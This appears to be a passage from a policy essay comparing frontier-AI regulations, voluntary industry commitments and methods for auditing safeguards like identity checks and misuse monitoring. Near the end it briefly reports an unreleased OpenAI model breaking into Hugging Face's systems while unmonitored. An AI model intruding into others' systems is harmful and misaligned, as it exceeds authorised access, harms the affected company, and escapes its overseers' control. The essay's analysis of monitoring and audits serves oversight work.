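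New York's RAISE Act has much the same design, and Anterola and colleagues give the same definition of catastrophic harm for both laws. Neither state's fines are large for the companies involved. A developer with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 18 minutes. An official finding would probably worry the company more than the fine, because it would be embarrassing and could be used as evidence in a later lawsuit.

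### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must define measurable risk tiers, based mostly on what a model can do, and explain how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable by the company's own criteria, the company must reduce it or hold the model back.

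The code is more demanding about testing than the American state laws. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods to test for four kinds of risk, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and must usually bring in outside evaluators. But the code doesn't specify a benchmark or a score. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The maximum fine for the developer with $30 billion in revenue would be $900 million. The Commission can also demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which makes its powers the strongest in the table.

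The Commission could use those powers to create something close to a common minimum standard. Its AI Office reviews each signatory's criteria, so it could ask any company with a threshold laxer than the strictest in use to explain why, and keep asking until the thresholds converged. To do this well, the Office would need its own view of how much capability is too much. It would have little to base that view on in biology, where nobody has yet derived a defensible number.

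### A classified threshold in Washington

A US administration that opposes AI regulation has come closest to creating common benchmarks with a common threshold. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, told officials to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

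A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help choose those partners. The order rules out using this section of the order to create a mandatory license or approval, so a developer whose model crosses the threshold is offered a review it can decline. Voluntary measures can still be effective, as when OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to.

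In August, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta agreed to a framework based on the order. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration doesn't plan to publish it. The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither term had a clear definition. It also appears to leave out models with downloadable weights, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most.

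Keeping a hazard test secret prevents developers from training on its questions, and attackers might learn from a published threshold which abilities the government fears. But secrecy removes much of the benefit of a common threshold. A developer that would add safeguards if its rivals did can't see whether their models have crossed the threshold, and neither can customers or the public. The government could partly fix this by publishing only the name of each covered model and the safeguards its developer adopted.

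### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require outside audits but let developers set their own thresholds. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), large developers would have to write, publish and follow a framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk. The framework would have to meet minimum requirements, and an independent auditor would check each year whether the company was complying with it. Legislators could add a common threshold to the minimum requirements.

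The largest developers would face more frequent checks. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* gives the cut-offs for this group as $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. These developers would have to bring in a licensed "independent verification organization" at least every six months. The verifiers would see unredacted documents, and could lose their licenses for misrepresentation or for failing to stay independent of the industry.

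A supporter of the bill argues in Policy Gradients that verifiers would compete for business and build up reputations, and that no developer would want a verifier known for being slow or incompetent. That is probably true, but a developer might also prefer one known for leniency. The threat of losing a license helps only if the Department of Commerce can recognize a bad assessment, so officials would have to repeat some of the verifiers' work. The writer also wants the government to keep a strong measurement capability of its own.

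LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists three Republicans and two Democrats as sponsors. The bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, and it will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January. Its prospects looked poor at the end of September, when Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse.

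OpenAI's plan for a federal law would require an evaluation by CAISI, the government's AI testing center, before release. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that CAISI couldn't block a release under this plan, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish on time. If a thorough evaluation took six weeks and the deadline were four, developers could release every model before CAISI had finished.

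### The companies' own plans

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for testing frontier models, based on FINRA, the private organization that regulates American brokerage firms. He called for testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Changing the tests often would help with saturation, but a score of 50 on this year's test may mean something different from 50 on next year's, so the body would have to set a new trigger with each new test.

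The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published plans within weeks of Hassabis's. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that all three wanted outsiders to test models before release and a single body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. They disagreed about how much power the government should have. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

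By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body without the government, which they hoped to launch by early 2027 and tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Nobody has said what the Authority could do to a member that broke its rules, and the reports mention no particular test or trigger.

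Without government backing, the comparison with FINRA is weak. American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. A federal agency oversees FINRA's rules. A developer that disliked one of the Authority's thresholds could leave, though leaving could still be costly if large customers or insurers insisted on the Authority's certificate.

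On 29 September, the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks.
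- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

None of the four layers includes a named test or a level of ability at which a model needs safeguards. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to wording quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). An auditor applying that standard would catch a company whose monitoring had broken down, but not one whose monitoring worked as designed and was too weak, because the company decides what the controls are intended to do.

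Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Those meetings are the most likely place for a common threshold to emerge soon. However, neither Microsoft, Amazon nor any Chinese developer signed the accord.

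### Industry, national law or international agreement

The argument for starting with industry is mostly about speed. The companies know the tests, can revise a standard in weeks, and don't need to wait for Congress. *The AI policy window is open* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposes building voluntary standards now, "with or without government support", to complement mandatory rules. OpenAI also supports SB 53, the RAISE Act and four other California bills, including one on independent safety assessors and one on AI auditors. It hopes states will converge on rules that Congress can later adopt.

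Critics doubt that companies will bind themselves when it costs them money. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race will reduce the danger. An industry body could also give companies a respectable way to agree on a threshold just above what their latest models can do. Competitors who agree to hold back products could face antitrust claims unless the law protects them.

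Unlike the other instruments, liability doesn't need a threshold, because a court decides after the harm whether the developer was careless. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach. A published common minimum threshold could make such cases easier to decide, since a developer that had ignored it would struggle to argue it had taken reasonable care. But a lawsuit is a poor remedy for a pandemic, and the damages could exceed what any company can pay.

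A national law could bind companies that would rather not join, but its critics disagree about what would go wrong. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said the administration's private review framework was becoming a "de facto licensing regime." Smaller developers told Nolan that customers might start to prefer government-approved closed models, which would strengthen the largest companies. Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has the opposite complaint about the framework and wants a civilian agency to oversee AI where the public can question it. A published threshold that applied only to the most capable models would partly address each objection.

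National law also doesn't bind developers abroad. If American companies had to guard every model above a certain level, an attacker could download a Chinese model of similar ability a few months later. On 22 September, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, according to Stan. Elon Musk suggested that the large American developers and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" test one another's models before release. Rubio-Licht doubts that Chinese companies would be easy to persuade. Even if they agreed to share test scores, each government would have to let foreigners inspect safeguards on models it may regard as strategic assets.

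An international agreement would come far too late if it took as long as the one on chemical labels, but countries can start without a treaty. The EU could use its existing powers to press companies toward a minimum threshold, and American companies that sell in Europe would have to meet it there. A developer usually trains one model for all its markets, so other countries would probably get some of the protection, though a company could instead withhold the model from Europe.

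### Checking the safeguards

Whoever enforces a threshold has to check what happens after a model crosses it. Anterola and colleagues say that a mature version of their cyber calculation would need audited measurements of safeguard performance instead of their own estimates. They calculated that safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access, and a benchmark can't show whether a company has achieved that reduction.

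Suppose that 1,000 criminals would use a model for attacks if anyone could sign up, and that each would do the same amount of harm. The developer instead checks customers' identities and monitors what they do.

| Criminals who pass the identity checks | Share of those whom monitoring misses | Criminals still using the model | Within 1.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 20 (2%) | No |
| 50 | 20% | 10 (1%) | Yes |
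| 100 | 20% | 20 (2%) | No |
| 50, mostly skilled | 60% | 30 (3%) | No |

The model and its score are the same in every row. The last row is the most worrying because criminals who can fool an identity check are probably also better at hiding what they do. An auditor who tested the two safeguards separately, using ordinary applicants for one and clumsy attackers for the other, would overestimate how well they work together.

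Failure rates can also mislead when people can try again. If an identity check wrongly accepts 5% of fraudulent applications, someone who applies up to 20 times under different names has about a 64% chance of getting in, assuming each attempt is independent. The auditor therefore needs to know how many determined people get through, as well as how many applications do.

Testing this takes more work than reading a policy. An auditor could apply under false names, attempt realistic misuse, and record how often nobody stops it. If 100 attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 1.5% would take about 200 attempts with no successes. The attempts would also have to be as good as a real attacker's, so the auditor would need skilled people and the developer's permission to deceive its staff.

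Outsiders can't see some safeguards. When an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring on that model. An outsider with only a customer's access couldn't have discovered this, and a yearly audit might have missed it. Amodei has proposed giving outside evaluators "employee-like access", and Rubio-Licht reports that the FRONTIER Act would also place evaluators inside the development process. Such evaluators could check each week which models a developer was monitoring.

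Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behavior on their own. Bogen wants common standards of measurement, a way to report failed checks to the outsiders they affect, and a duty to fix what the testers find. If a common threshold set the limit at 1.5% and an audit found that 3% of criminals could still use a model, that duty could require the developer to restrict access until a repeat test came in under the limit.
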